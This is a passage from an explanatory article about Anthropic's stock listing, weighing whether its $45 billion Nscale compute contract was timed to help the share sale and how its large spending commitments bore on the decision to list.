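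Now that the shares trade every day, their price could give a better indication of whether investors welcome more commitments, for example if Anthropic signs the second Nscale contract and announces nothing else that day. But the contract's $45 billion is only about 5 per cent of the existing total, so the effect could be too small to notice.

### Was the Nscale deal timed for the listing?

Anthropic signed the Nscale deal before the listing, but there is no good evidence that it timed the deal to help the share sale. It had already started the listing process by then, and it was signing large contracts all year. The news broke 12 weeks after the confidential draft and 12 weeks before the pricing, so "ahead of the IPO" is accurate about the date.

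Anthropic did not announce the deal, which became public through leaks and other companies' disclosures. This is modest evidence against deliberate timing, because Anthropic would probably have announced a deal meant to impress investors. The evidence is only modest because American law limits how a company can promote itself before an offering, although Anthropic could still have announced ordinary business. Anthropic also knew that the contract would count towards the total in its prospectus.

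The contract was too small to make much difference to the listing. Without it, the published total would have been about $856 billion, and few investors would have decided differently. Nscale, which was about to file for its own offering, had much more to gain from the contract.

The commitments as a whole more plausibly encouraged Anthropic to list. It submitted its draft in June, and by the end of that month it had probably signed most of the $900.9 billion. Few private investors can supply money on that scale year after year. But private investors had just given Anthropic $65 billion, so listing was not its only option. Anthropic also had a reason to list before OpenAI. Rolfes argued in June that the first of the two to publish its accounts would set the standard for judging the other.
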